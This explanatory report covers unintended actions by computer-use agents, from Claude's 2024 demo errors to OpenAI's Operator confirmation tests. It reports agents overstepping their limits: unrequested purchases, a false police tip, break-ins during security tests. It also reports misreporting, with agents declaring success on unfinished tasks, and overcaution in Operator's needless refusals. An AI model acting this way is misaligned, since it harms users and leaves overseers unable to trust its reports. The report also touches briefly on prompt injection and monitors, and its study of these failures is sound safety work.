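# Unintended actions by computer-use agents in early deployments

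## How computer-use agents work and what counts as an unintended action

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a desktop or in a browser by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through the windows, buttons, menus and forms of the graphical interface until it judges the task finished. The first public releases came in late 2024. Since then, agents have occasionally done things that nobody asked for. One bought groceries when its user wanted a price comparison, and another sent a police force a false tip. Whether such an action counts as a fault depends on what the user meant, which usually differs somewhat from what the user typed.

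### From request to click

The model inside a computer-use agent never touches a mouse. It takes in text and pictures and puts out text, and an ordinary program, which a developer writes, turns that text into mouse and keyboard events on some machine. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, described the arrangement on the day the AI company Anthropic first offered it: the developer provides the computer and sends screenshots to Claude, Anthropic's model, and Claude sends back commands. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers, covers the version in use in autumn 2026, with "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop" as a sample request. The steps run like this:

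1. The user types the request. The program passes it to the model along with a list of the actions on offer.
2. The model asks for a screenshot, and the program captures the screen and returns the image.
3. The model picks an action. It might be a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the image and 742 from the top, or some text to type, or a key combination.
4. The program carries out the action on the machine.
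5. The program reports back, usually with a fresh screenshot, and the model picks its next action in light of it.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat without any input from the user. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text instead of requesting an action, or when the program reaches a turn limit (ten in Anthropic's sample code). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. Google's *Computer Use* describes the same kind of program for developers who build on Google's models.

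Some errors in this loop can occur regardless of anyone's intentions. The model sees the screen as a series of still screenshots. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's account of the 2024 release, compares this to a flipbook and notes that Claude can miss a notification that appears and disappears between screenshots. According to the developer guide, Claude also sometimes assumes an action worked and continues without checking.

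Coordinate errors can also cause misplaced clicks. The model gives positions in the pixels of the image it received, but the program often has to shrink the screenshot first to fit a size limit. For example, Anthropic's sample code shrinks a 1512 by 982 screenshot to about 88% of its width and height, so a click that the model places at (800, 600) belongs at roughly (909, 682) on the real screen. If the program doesn't convert the coordinates, it will click about 109 pixels too far left and 82 too high, even though the model chose the right position in the image.

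Recent versions also let the model send a short sequence of actions in one turn, such as clicking a box, typing into it, and taking a screenshot. The typed text goes wherever the click put the cursor. The program should stop if an action fails, but a click on the wrong button does not register as a failure. Because one turn can now complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential steps to make that check before every action.

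### One set of actions for every program

Claude's list of actions has 17 entries, all things a person does at a computer, such as clicking, double-clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, holding a key, waiting, and zooming in to read small print. These actions are enough to operate almost any program because people already use almost any program this way. Software that acts on other software has traditionally needed an API, a programming interface that somebody has to build for each application. When GitHub (2026) announced computer use for its Copilot assistant, it gave older software without an API as a reason for the feature. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model adapted to others.

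Because of this generality, a click's effect depends on the page. When a shop offers an API, orders go through a dedicated command, which a developer can block by name. But the same left click at (512, 742) can show the next photograph on one page and pay for a room on another, so a safeguard has to take into account the page as well as the click to catch the payment.

Some agents use more than screenshots. GitHub's Copilot also reads any text and labels an app makes accessible, and Anthropic has a separate browser tool that acts on the web page itself. Labels help an agent find the right button, but they don't help it decide whether the user wants that button pressed.

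### What the user leaves unsaid

The intended scope of a request is the set of actions the user would accept as part of it, whether or not the request mentions them. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, where an agent deviates when it acts outside the set of acceptable actions the user envisions. Users usually state the result they want but not how to reach it, so the agent has to infer the rest from context, shared assumptions and the security norms of the field. Jones, Zhang and colleagues argue that listing every constraint is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of asking in ordinary language.

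Suppose a user types "find me a hotel in Leeds". The request doesn't include dates, a budget or the number of guests. Few users would object if the agent opened a booking site, dismissed a cookie banner, set a price filter and scrolled through forty results, though they asked for none of these steps. Most would object if it entered their phone number to unlock member prices, paid for a non-refundable room, or canceled a reservation they already had for that night. Holding a room with free cancellation is a gray area, because "find" can mean "look for" or "get". One user might be grateful because hotels were filling up, and another might be annoyed at having to cancel.

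Small differences in wording also change whether an agent succeeds. OpenAI gave its agent two prompts for the same task, finding a London concert hall with 150 seats. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave an end time and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did not. Ten attempts per prompt is a small sample, and the agent's failures were unfinished tasks rather than unwanted actions. Still, a user would probably have considered the two prompts the same request.

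Permissions are less specific than the scope of a task. Copilot asks before it takes control of an app, and the user can choose to always allow that app. A user who allows the browser so that Copilot can search for hotels has also allowed it to pay for one. The usual remedy is a confirmation, in which the agent asks for the user's approval before an action with outside effects, such as submitting an order. This works only when the agent recognizes that it has reached such an action.

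In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently labeled individual steps from agents' recorded runs and largely agreed on which were off-task. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the material was fairly clear-cut. More than half of the off-task steps came from successful attacks, and the researchers had deliberately inserted others into normal runs. A more ambiguous action, such as holding a room with free cancellation, would be a harder test.

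### Slips, overreach and drift

An unintended action is one outside the intended scope that the user did not ask for and no attacker induced. Such actions can have quite different causes, and the Leeds search is broad enough to cover all of them.

A slip comes from misreading the screen or clicking the wrong place, as when the agent tries to open the next photo of a bedroom and hits the "Reserve" button beside it. In overreach, the agent serves the task but goes further than the user authorized, as when it finds a good room at a good price and books it on the user's saved card. In drift, the agent's actions no longer serve the task, as when it leaves the hotel listings and starts reading about the history of Leeds market.

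Ning and colleagues make similar distinctions. They consider an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Overreach violates the condition on consequences and drift violates the one on contribution, but clumsiness violates neither. An agent that searches the wrong month, notices and starts again has wasted time but stayed within scope.

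Slips are harder to classify. Jones and colleagues exclude them from their definition. Their example is an agent that knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. They call this a general mistake that better models will probably stop making, and focus on agents that misunderstand the user's intention and then competently carry out the wrong plan. The difference may not matter to the user who lost the file, but it affects how to fix the problem, because reading the screen more accurately doesn't help an agent that has wrongly concluded the user wants to buy something.

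It is often hard to tell a slip from an overreach from the outside. An unwanted booking looks the same on a bank statement whether the agent clicked the wrong button or chose to make the booking. Jones and colleagues rely on the reasoning the model writes as it works, which they concede is an imperfect proxy because it may not match what produced the action. Where nobody has published the agent's reasoning, classifying a case means judging which explanation is more likely.

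Misuse differs from unintended action because the user asks for something harmful and gets it, so the action is one the user wanted. Prompt injection is a separate problem in which an attacker plants text in a page or file that leads the agent to follow someone other than its user. Developers have not always classified these problems the same way. In 2024, Anthropic discussed injection and misuse as two separate concerns, while in 2025 OpenAI listed injection under "model mistakes", together with typos in emails and purchases of the wrong item.

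These problems are worth separating because their defenses differ. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots Claude receives, and when one detects an apparent planted instruction, Claude has to check whether the instruction came from the user. That filter would not have stopped the booking in Leeds, because the page contained nothing hostile. A line such as "only one room left" is a borderline case, because the hotel wrote it to hurry human buyers, but it could also hurry an agent without any attack.

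### The releases

The products behind the known cases came out over about two years.

- October 2024: Anthropic released computer use on October 22 as a public beta for developers, with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work on which people manage 70 to 75%. Anthropic had already met some odd errors while recording its launch demonstrations.
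- January 2025: OpenAI released Operator on January 23 to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States. As described in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it worked in a remote browser of its own, which the user could take over at any point. The model behind it scored 38.1% on OSWorld.
- July 2025: OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent on July 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* extended access to the cheaper Plus plan and to Team accounts.
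- October 2025: Google offered developers a model for operating browsers and phones, with Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*.
- Spring 2026: Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, could take direct control of the user's own computer, and Google was preparing a rival, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini readies agent to drive your Mac and ‘organize your files’*.
- September 2026: Meta released its Muse agent on September 8. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes as always-on agents with their own cloud computers. With permission they can work on the owner's laptop as well.
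- October and November 2026: GitHub put Copilot's computer use into public preview on October 1. Friedman (2026), in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, announced the same ability for Google's Gemini app on November 19.

Over that period, agents gained more access to things users care about. The 2024 demonstration ran inside an isolated virtual computer with a few programs. Gemini for Mac works with the user's own apps and websites, in a background window so the user can do other things. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it handles tasks involving dozens of actions, and that users can follow it in a preview pane and approve key actions. Developers building their own agents may get fewer safeguards by default. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a confirmation requirement for sensitive or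 irreversible actions as optional for business customers.

The agents also got much better at using computers. Furze (2026), a consultant who had written about the 2024 beta, now writes in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use is mostly solved. This should mean fewer slips, but not necessarily less overreach. Anthropic still warns developers in its 2026 guide that Claude may "take unexpected actions to solve problems".

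Scope is harder to judge in Dots because some of its work starts without a request. When an agent has no task, it looks for ways to be useful, and it has no instruction from which to infer what the owner would accept. During that time, OpenAI makes the agent's connections to the owner's apps read-only, so it cannot send or change anything.

### How cases come to light, and why they give no rate

Some cases come from the developers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups its examples into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Its claim of minimal harm covers only the cases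 it had identified to date. Other cases come from journalists who try a product and write up what it did, or from people who received a message that no human decided to send.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, gathers many of these reports, but its entries can rest on little evidence. *Incident 1028*, on Operator's grocery purchase, is based on a single Washington Post article. A machine classifier labeled the cause "lack of capability or robustness", which could equally describe a misplaced click or a mistaken decision to buy. The database also adds later cases that resemble a known one to the first entry as "variants", so the number of entries understates the number of events. An ordinary entry also requires a report published elsewhere, so the database misses cases where a user cancels an unwanted order and tells only a friend.

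The rate of unintended actions is the number of such actions divided by the number of tasks. Incident reports capture an unknown fraction of the actions and don't count the tasks. A report of one unintended grocery order is consistent with a fault in one of every ten tasks or one in a million. Newspapers and databases also favor strange and costly incidents, so the mix of reported cases is a poor guide to the mix of actual ones. Mundane errors are probably the most underreported.

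Even a company with all the logs can miss incidents if its search leaves some of them out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests, which is more serious than a stray click. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, looked closely at 9.2 million of them, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

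Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that rate means very little. The transcripts came largely from tests and training, the first pass selected only a small share of them based on signs of internet access, and the count excluded anything milder than a break-in.

In controlled tests, researchers know how many tasks they ran, so they have the denominator for a rate of unintended actions, but they have trouble getting the numerator. Ning and colleagues found spontaneous cases too sporadic to collect in bulk, so they had a language model devise plausible deviations and merged these into normal runs. Jones and colleagues, who call earlier work on the risk of unintended actions "largely anecdotal", reworded harmless requests until agents did something harmful, so their percentages apply to requests selected to elicit harmful behavior.

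## Claude's errors while Anthropic recorded its demonstrations

The earliest documented cases are two errors that Anthropic described in its post on how it had built computer use, published at the tool's launch on October 22, 2024. Claude made both while staff were filming it. In one, it "accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording", and the team lost all the footage. In the other, it left a coding demonstration and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Neither error seems to have done more than waste some of Anthropic's time. But nobody had attacked the agent, and it is hard to imagine a request that would have authorized either action.

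### What Anthropic published

The post describes each error in one sentence. Anthropic also posted footage of the Yellowstone episode on X, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer*. Landymore's *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration*, in Futurism, describes a video in which Claude opens Google and browses pictures of the park.

Anthropic did not publish a full transcript of either run, and it gave no cause beyond the word "accidentally". Without the request, the screenshots Claude received, the text it wrote alongside each action and the coordinates of each click, outsiders have to reason from what Anthropic said about the model in general. Anthropic also picked these two errors because they were "amusing", out of an unknown number of takes, so it is unclear how often Claude made such errors.

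### How a click could stop the recording

Claude places the cursor by counting pixels across and down the screenshot. Anthropic wrote that accurate counting was critical and that models find it difficult without specific training, just as they often miscount the A's in "banana". Willison noted on launch day that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give coordinates on a screenshot. The tool came with instructions for Claude to aim for the center of a button and, if a click seemed to do nothing, to adjust the position and try again.

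Claude can click only on the machine it controls, so the screen recorder, or at least one of its controls, must have been on that machine. Screen recorders tend to have a small stop button, often among the icons at the edge of the screen, and the 2024 model could not zoom in to check what it was clicking. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists system tray icons and checkboxes among the elements that Claude still has trouble clicking. It gives an example in which a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display shrinks to about 5 pixels by the time the model sees it.

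The simplest explanation is that Claude was aiming at something near the recorder's stop button and clicked the button by mistake. Because Claude sees the screen as a series of screenshots, it could then have missed any brief message that the recording had stopped. Claude was also trained on only a few simple programs, so it may have had little practice with controls like the recorder's.

Stopping a recorder usually leaves a saved file, so it is unclear why a single click would have destroyed the footage. The recorder may have shown a save prompt that a later click dismissed, or the half-finished take may have been useless.

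Claude may also have clicked exactly where it aimed. It could have mistaken the stop button for part of the demonstration, which would still be a slip, or closed the recorder on purpose because a panel was in its way, which would be overreach. Anthropic's 2026 guide recommends drawing the model's clicks on the screenshots it was looking at, which would help show whether Claude missed its target. A click a few pixels short of some other button means poor aim. If the click landed in the middle of the stop button, the text Claude wrote beside it becomes the main evidence. Anthropic's staff could presumably read that text, and they used the word "accidentally", so a slip is the most likely explanation.

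### Three explanations for the Yellowstone photos

The Yellowstone episode is harder to explain, since opening Google and browsing photos takes several actions and a single bad click is only one.

Claude's switch to the Yellowstone photos could still have started with a bad click. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang et al., 2024), a case study of the beta, lists what determines each of Claude's actions: the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the stored screenshots from earlier in the run. The current screenshot therefore has a lot of influence. If a click meant for the code editor opened a browser page with a photo of the park, clicking on the next photo would be a fairly natural thing for the model to do. Claude may also have had little practice at leaving a web page it reached by mistake, because Anthropic kept it off the internet during its computer-use training. If this is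 what happened, the log would show an off-target click just before Claude left the editor and no mention of Yellowstone until the park was on the screen.

Another possibility is that Claude lost track of the task over a long run. The instruction is a short piece of text at the start, followed by a growing number of screenshots. It stays in the model's input but may have less and less effect on the next action. If so, Claude should have left the task late in the run, its text should have stopped mentioning the code by then, and repeating the request halfway through should help. Anthropic did not say how long the demonstration had been running.

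The last possible explanation is a stray association. Models like Claude usually choose their output partly at random, so an unlikely continuation comes up now and then, and a file name or some sample text could have made a search for the park more likely. Claude may also have had a reason at first, such as wanting a picture for the program it was writing, and then kept looking after it had one. In either case, the log would show Claude typing the search itself, probably with a sentence announcing it.

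If Claude typed the word "Yellowstone" into Google before anything on the screen mentioned it, a misclick can't fully explain the departure. Anthropic would need experiments to separate the other two explanations. It could restart the run many times from the screenshot just before the departure. If Claude went to the photos in most of the reruns, something on the screen or in the history was leading it there, and if it did so once in a thousand, chance is a better explanation. Restarting from the same screenshot with the earlier history removed would then show whether the length of the run mattered. The explanations can also combine, for example if a misclick does more damage late in a run.

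### What early testers saw

Other people were using the same model that month, and some of them published much more detail than Anthropic did.

Hu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, gave Claude 20 tasks across 12 programs and websites on Windows and macOS, with a person watching throughout. Claude completed 16. One of the failures looks a little like the Yellowstone episode. Claude had to find Formula 1 on the Fox Sports website. It opened a menu of sports, did not see Formula 1, and went to the "Account" page, which asked it to log in. It should have scrolled down. The clicks alone would not have shown why Claude left the menu, but Claude wrote that it expected the account page to offer a way of managing more sports.

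In two of the other failures, Claude announced success on a task it had not finished, once on a resume in Word and once in PowerPoint. The researchers found that it often misjudged whether it was done. It also took screenshots only when it seemed to need them, which the researchers considered an advantage because it saved time and money. Taking fewer screenshots also gives an agent fewer chances to notice that it is on the wrong page.

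At least one of the 16 successes is debatable. Claude was asked to collect a display and its accessories on Apple's website. When a pop-up offered a warranty plan, Claude added the three-year version to the cart. The researchers thought this was reasonable because the user wanted all the accessories, but some users would not consider a warranty an accessory.

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had access about a week before the launch and described his experience in *When you give a Claude a mouse*, published on One Useful Thing. He told Claude to win a browser game about making paperclips. It made more than 100 moves without asking him anything. It tried different prices, misread the results and kept the price too low. When he told it to raise the price, it did so, then made the same arithmetic mistake and overruled him. After his virtual desktop crashed for the second time, Claude tried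 several ways to repair it, gave up and declared victory.

Wasted effort of this kind also cost money. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* mentions a newsletter author who paid $4 for a 15-minute research task.

In these reports, Claude mostly failed by doing the task badly, either holding on to a wrong plan or assuming that a step had worked. Anthropic had warned Mollick about the second habit in a list of prompting tips. Claude never turned to something unrelated to its task. The reports cover a few dozen tasks at most, too few to show much about how rare such excursions were, but they suggest that the Yellowstone incident was unusual even for this model.

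### Was Claude bored?

Landymore wrote that a human employee who did this would be diagnosed with terminal boredom, though he warned in the same sentence against treating models as people. A Windows Central headline quoted the line "Claude has ADHD". Anthropic encouraged these comparisons to people a little by writing that Claude "took a break".

Boredom in people builds up during monotonous work, so a bored agent should leave repetitive tasks more often than varied ones. In Mollick's paperclip game, Claude repeatedly clicked the same button and took a screenshot, in a run that lasted nearly an hour. Mollick counted its persistence among its strengths. A single run can't settle the question, but it is some evidence against boredom.

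Claude's trained parameters do not change while it works, so any difference between its fifth action and its two-hundredth has to come from the text and images that have accumulated in its input. By varying that history, researchers can measure whether a long, dull one makes a model more likely to leave its task, and the result would be the same whether or not anyone called it boredom. Calling it boredom also doesn't show which of the three explanations above is correct.

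Wandering off is more usefully defined by the purpose of each step. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 smaller goals and had people mark which goal each step of an agent's run was aimed at. Independent annotators agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.987 out of 1). A step aimed at none of the goals is irrelevant to the task, and annotators can identify it without guessing at the agent's state of mind. By this measure, agents still wander in 2026. Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps in runs where it achieved every goal.

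Those steps need not be as strange as the Yellowstone photos, because rechecking a finished file also counts as irrelevant. In a separate analysis, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) found that drift away from the goal almost never took up more than 2% of an agent's activity. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per run on that test, so 2% would be about six steps. Even with an average that low, an agent could occasionally drift for much longer.

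### OSWorld scores in late 2026

Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld when the next-best model that worked from screenshots had 7.7%. The researchers who run the test have since published verified results on a revised version, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces them. Because the versions differ, the first row of this table is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
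|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The best models passed the human score of 70 to 75% during 2026. The highest score, 90.2%, belongs to an agent that can also write code.

The tasks in OSWorld are short, though, taking a person a median of about two minutes. XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the verified short tasks and 20.6% of the long ones. Scores have since risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% as of September, counting partial credit. Steel.dev, which keeps another leaderboard, reports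 that the model fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in a run for which Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading.

### Which error better accuracy would remove

More accurate clicking should prevent most errors like the lost recording, but some clicks miss because of timing. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up keeps moving around a booking page. The agents correctly found its close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time they clicked.

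Accurate agents can also damage other things on the machine they share with the user. One agent in the same study clicked accurately throughout, but it noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk and risked a crash. Filming from outside the machine Claude was controlling would have been an easier way to protect the recording than building a better model. Per-app permissions give weaker protection. Anthropic warns users of its current desktop product that clicking a link in an email app can open Chrome even if they never allowed Claude to use Chrome.

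Accuracy does much less to reduce drift. OSWorld checks the computer's state at the end of a run, so an agent that stopped to look at Yellowstone and then went back and finished the code would pass. Claude Opus 5 likewise achieved every goal despite long irrelevant stretches. A detour that uses up the step limit does make the agent fail the task, so higher scores probably reflect somewhat less wandering, but only indirectly.

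The remaining failures also seem to come more from poor judgment than from inaccurate clicking. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. About 15% of those scores were wrong because the benchmark rejected a valid result or the task was broken. Among the real failures, bad planning and failure to check results were more common than misread screens and misplaced clicks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on a version of OSWorld 2.0 but went beyond its authorized goals in 48% of cases on a test of hard or impossible tasks, which suggests that skill and staying in scope are separate.

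An agent is more likely to drift off task when the task is longer, even if its chance of drifting at each step stays the same. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the agent would have about a 0.3% chance of drifting at least once over the roughly 30 steps of an old OSWorld task, and about a 3% chance over 300 steps. Developers would need to cut the rate per step tenfold to keep the share of runs with drift the same.

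## What OpenAI's tests of Operator found before its release

The *Operator System Card* (2025), published with Operator's release in January, reports that OpenAI ran the model on 100 ordinary tasks without safeguards and found 13 errors, five of them hard to undo or possibly severe. Anthropic did not say how many tasks its two anecdotes came from. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before risky steps, which OpenAI says cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. A real user's protection depended on how reliably Operator asked and how carefully the user read the question.

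### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

OpenAI chose prompts that resembled what it expected people to use Operator for, such as purchases and email management. It counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
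- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder for the user to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

These errors look much more ordinary than the Yellowstone detour. Each time, Operator seems to have been working on the user's request and got part of it wrong. OpenAI described each error in only a phrase, so it's hard to tell slips from overreach. The misaddressed email was probably a slip, perhaps a wrong pick from a list of suggested contacts. The label removals could be either. Operator may have mistakenly ticked the box that selects every message, or it may have removed the labels on purpose because that seemed to help with the task.

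The severity of an error also depends on when someone notices it. A wrong date on a medication reminder takes seconds to correct, but a user who relies on the reminder may only notice the mistake after missing the medication. Email labels are easy to restore if the user remembers which emails had them, but that is unlikely after a bulk removal.

A sample of 100 prompts is small. If the prompts had been a random sample of everything people ask Operator to do, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 21% for all errors and from about 2% to 11% for the serious ones. But the sample can't have been random, because Operator had no public users yet and OpenAI had to guess what they would ask for. The card doesn't list the prompts, so outsiders can't judge how good the guess was.

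### Confirmations, refusals and watch mode

OpenAI sorted tasks and individual actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Buying the wrong shoes does little harm and is easy to undo, so Operator could buy shoes if it checked with the user before paying. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and blocked it.

The card includes two examples of Operator asking for confirmation. In one, the user wants to email someone for a password reset, and Operator drafts the message and asks whether to send it. In the other, the user wants to delete every email under a GitHub label, and Operator selects the emails and asks whether to proceed. The second user had already explicitly requested the deletion, so being asked again could only help them catch an error in carrying it out, such as selecting the wrong emails.

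Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI placed ahead of every conversation, also covered when Operator should ask the user for confirmation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and Willison (2025) posted excerpts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* three days after the launch. Operator had to ask "before the final step of any task with external side effects", which included purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It was told not to ask "before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps."

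Under this rule, Operator asks for confirmation at the last moment when the user can still stop the action. This works well in an online shop, where checkout is a separate page, but less well in an email program, where one click on "remove label" can immediately change every selected message. That click counts as editing data, so Operator should ask first, but it can only do so if it recognizes that an ordinary menu entry is the final step.

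Operator has already made most of the choices by the time it asks the user to confirm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how agents and people cope with manipulative web design, found that Operator asked before placing orders, but participants were still frustrated that it had chosen among several reasonable options without consulting them. A user who approves the order may never learn that a cheaper option existed.

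Refusals don't depend on the user's attention. OpenAI trained Operator to decline bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whom to hire from a pile of applications. On a set of artificially generated examples, it declined 94% of the tasks it should have. These refusals made Operator less useful, and the first version also refused other tasks too readily. In an addendum on the version that replaced it in May, OpenAI (2025) reported that the original had needlessly refused 30% of the time in a test of agentic requests, compared with 13% for the new one.

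On sensitive sites such as email and financial services, Operator worked in watch mode, which required the user to be present. It paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the task stayed paused until the user returned to monitor it. Three of the five serious errors involved email, so watch mode would probably have kept a user present when they happened, though it could not ensure that the user was reading the screen.

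Operator asked the user to take over the browser for logins and payment details. This safeguard covered any purchase that required typing in a card number, but not purchases on a shopping site where the user had already logged in and saved a card.

### Whether anything outside the model enforced the question

The model behind Operator appears to have decided for itself whether to ask for the user's approval, based on its training and system prompt. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to ask before finalizing tasks with outside effects. In the launch post, it wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before significant actions but "requires" supervision on sensitive sites. The May addendum mentions training data meant to teach the model when OpenAI wants it to ask for confirmation. OpenAI did not describe any software that would have held back a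 purchase until the user approved it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), which covers Operator's successor, lists among the risks that the agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should". Operator did this when it bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to find some.

OpenAI also expected that a sentence in the prompt could stop the model from asking for confirmation. It published one of the prompts it used for the OSWorld benchmark, which gives the model full authority to act and adds, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." That instruction is reasonable for an unsupervised benchmark, but it would have left the model stuck if software had blocked unapproved actions.

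*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a later study by University of Washington researchers, classifies ways of enforcing a user's permissions by how much control they give the user. Ordinary code and direct decisions by the user give the most control, while relying on the agent's best effort, with nothing to enforce the permission, gives the least. Operator's confirmations look like decisions by the user, but they belong closer to the best-effort end because the model determined whether the user was asked. Michael and Roesner also tried ChatGPT's agent mode in mid-2026. They found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, where the agent freely opened Gmail, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so outside that browser.

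OpenAI built some checks outside the model. It blocked certain sites, and a second model watched the screen for planted instructions and paused Operator when it found any. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API from March 2025 faced a stricter version. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user automating Windows found that the program stopped with an error until it acknowledged a warning about suspected malicious instructions. The system card mentions a similar check for sensitive sites, but none for purchases or messages.

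A monitor for checkout pages would probably have been feasible, since OpenAI already had a model checking the screen for a subtler problem. The monitor would have made mistakes too, and it would have interrupted people whose agent had just asked for the same confirmation. Still, the monitor and the agent's own requests would together have missed less than either alone if they failed for different reasons.

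### What 92% recall means in use

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action to measure its confirmation recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asks for it. Operator averaged 92%, which corresponds to roughly 49 tasks in which it went ahead without asking.

The average could hide large differences between categories. If OpenAI averaged over categories, Operator could have scored 92% by asking for confirmation every time in 18 of them and only 20% of the time in the other two. OpenAI published no breakdown for the original Operator. For ChatGPT agent in July, it reported 91.0% overall but 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages, so at least for that agent, most of the missed confirmations were for less critical actions.

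The July card also lists the original Operator at 90.8%, slightly below the January figure. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it warned that the test underestimates the true rate because many apparent failures are grading errors. The May 2025 version scored 94% on a rerun of the January test. Differences of a point or two probably don't mean much.

The 90% reduction in risk matters most to users, but it is the figure OpenAI said the least about. If it applies evenly to the five serious errors, the rate falls from 5 per 100 tasks to 0.5 per 100. Someone who gives Operator three tasks a day, or 1,095 a year, would still encounter five or six serious errors a year. Applying the confidence interval above gives a range of about two to twelve.

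This calculation assumes that the user's tasks resemble OpenAI's prompts and that the safeguards work equally well on every kind of error. The second assumption is doubtful. A user asked "Shall I send this to Anna?" can spot a wrong recipient immediately, but a user asked "Shall I save this reminder?" can spot a wrong date only if the question mentions the date or they look at the calendar entry.

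If a task, or a day of tasks, includes ten actions that each need a confirmation, and the misses are independent, then at 92% recall the chance that Operator asks all ten times is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43%. That leaves a 57% chance that it takes at least one of those actions without asking. The chance is 62% at 90.8% recall and 46% at 94%.

It is also doubtful that the ten actions are independent, because they may resemble each other. If they are ten nearly identical forms on one website, Operator may ask about all of them or none, and the chance of at least one miss would fall toward 8%. The chance would be higher than 57% for someone whose tasks mostly fall in a category where Operator seldom asks.

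When Operator acts without asking for confirmation, it usually still does what the user wanted, so the missing question does no harm and the user might not even notice it. Harm comes when Operator also makes a mistake, and nobody knows how often that happens. Mistakes and missing confirmations may well tend to occur together. For example, if Operator misreads a "Buy now" button as a link to the product page, it will click the wrong thing and also fail to ask first.

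OpenAI's test may not contain many cases in which Operator could take a risky action the user did not request. The system card describes the 607 tasks only as covering the categories in its policy on risky actions. If most of them requested the risky action outright, as both published examples do, then the test measured whether Operator asks before making a purchase the user ordered, rather than one nobody ordered, which is the case that matters for overreach.

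### Questions that nobody needed

OpenAI did not publish how often Operator asked for confirmation when it didn't need to. Recall alone can't show whether Operator asked sensibly, because an agent that asked before every click would have 100% recall. OpenAI did report false positives for the monitor that looks for planted instructions, which flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

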